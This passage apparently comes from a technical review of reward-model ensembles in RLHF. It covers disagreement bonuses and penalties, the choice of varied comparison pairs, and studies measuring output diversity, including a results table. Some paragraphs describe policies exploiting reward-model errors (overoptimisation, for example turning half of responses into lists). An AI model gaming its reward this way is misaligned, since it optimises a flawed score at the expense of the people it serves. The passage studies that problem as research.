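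The bonus generally raised success rates. With 5,000 labels, the robot's success at opening a drawer rose from 94% to 99%. In a test with a different learning algorithm and 10,000 labels, success at pressing a button rose from 35% to 51%, but the standard deviation across five runs was about 30 points. Liang and colleagues did not measure variety, and a robot that opened every drawer with the same movement could still score 100%. Because β shrinks, the robot eventually trains on little more than the mean. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), which gives drones a similar bonus, notes that such a bonus can also fade if the members come to agree over time, which may happen unless the developer resets them.

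Language-model researchers have mostly used other bonuses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen studies of exploration that use signals such as entropy, novelty or prediction error, but none that rewards disagreement among reward models. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) aims to steer a policy towards uncertain responses without estimating the uncertainty. *CDE* (2025) comes closest to the robotics method. Its bonus is the standard deviation across several value heads, which predict how much reward a response will eventually earn, but these heads learn from the policy's own rewards rather than from comparisons.

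A disagreement bonus could also encourage nonsense, because the ensemble members were trained on few labeled examples of it and may score it very differently. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses a similar problem by rewarding a response for differing in meaning from the closest of five others only if the response meets a quality threshold. A disagreement bonus for text would probably need a similar safeguard.

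### Penalties for disagreement

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward. Their ensemble consisted of five adapters on one backbone. To keep the adapters different, they stacked the adapters' weight matrices and rewarded a large value of

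nuclear norm / Frobenius norm

The nuclear norm is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm measures its overall size. If two adapters each have a single row of weights and both rows are (1, 0), the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1.41. Different weights don't guarantee different scores, but on a question-answering dataset this addition raised the ensemble's accuracy from 71.0% to 72.0%.

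In the summarisation experiment, the penalty limited the members' disagreement and prevented overoptimisation. Zhai and colleagues suspect that it also discouraged unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad. They did not measure how varied the policy's responses were.

The penalty could make the policy's text more or less varied. In the example with responses A, B and C, it makes the policy more uniform. But a policy can also become uniform by exploiting its reward model. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, this turned roughly half of the assistant's responses into lists. If a penalty prevents such exploitation, the policy may be more varied than one trained on the mean. In Zhai and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the penalised policy also did better than ordinary RLHF while staying closer to the starting model, and starting models tend to write more varied text.

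### Varied pairs from a policy with one answer

An ensemble can pick varied pairs for labelling without making the policy more varied. Asghari and colleagues give two example prompts from the Gemma study. One asks whether a remark about getting water from foods such as lettuce and melons is positive or negative. Out of 16 responses, the ensemble members disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair could reveal little more than a preference in wording, while a label on the second shows which answer people think is right.

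The other prompt is a question about why the US government issued Executive Order 6102, a 1933 order against hoarding gold. The two answers in the pair with the least disagreement were almost identical word for word, while those in the pair with the most disagreement reached the same conclusion but supported it differently.

The researchers chose these examples to be simple and extreme, and used the reward model before it was trained on any labels. The disagreement therefore came from untrained random networks, and the examples don't show what the ensemble learned later.

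Selection also can't add variety that the policy doesn't produce. During label collection, the Gemma policy sampled each token from its five most likely options, partly to make the responses more diverse. In the win-rate tests, it always took the most likely token, so it could give only one response to each prompt. The study therefore shows variety in the labelled pairs but provides no evidence about variety in the trained policy's responses.

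### Measuring variety directly

No published experiment seems to have compared the variety of text from language models trained with and without a reward-model ensemble. Such an experiment would train policies on the same comparisons, using a single reward model, an ensemble's mean, a bonus, a penalty and random draws. It would then sample several responses to each prompt from each policy and measure how much they differ.

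*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of measurement for a bonus that uses no ensemble. A small network predicts how the language model's internal state will change with the next token. The policy earns a bonus when the prediction is wrong, but only if it picked a token other than its most likely one. The bonus shrinks as the network learns.

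The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The table shows the results for Reddit summaries. "Distinct phrases" is the share of one- to five-word sequences that are distinct, so higher means more varied. "Similarity" measures how close the ten summaries are in meaning, so lower means more varied. Each cell gives the value before reinforcement learning, after ordinary RLHF, and after RLHF with the bonus.

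| Policy | Distinct phrases | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.40 → 0.21 → 0.28 | 0.54 → 0.70 → 0.67 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 0.36 → 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.76 → 0.75 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.37 → 0.17 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.70 → 0.68 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.35 → 0.23 → 0.29 | 0.56 → 0.67 → 0.66 |

Ordinary RLHF made the summaries much more alike in wording and meaning. The bonus restored between 8% and 51% of the lost variety in phrases but only 6% to 18% of that in meaning, without lowering the reward model's scores. Most of the added variety was therefore in wording, and some of it may come from the rule about the most likely token, which favours less predictable words whatever the small network has learned. A study of ensembles would need to measure both kinds of variety, because a policy that rephrased one idea ten times would look varied if only phrases were measured.

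*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) measured variety with an ensemble of policies rather than reward models. It trained them on maths problems with rewards based on their own answers. Although the policies started identical, training them separately on different parts of the data quickly made their answers and reasoning more varied. With the total fixed at 16 attempts per problem, going from two policies to four improved accuracy only slightly, and with eight the gains levelled off or began to reverse. Each of the eight policies had only two attempts per problem to learn from, and the extra training noise offset the benefit of greater variety.
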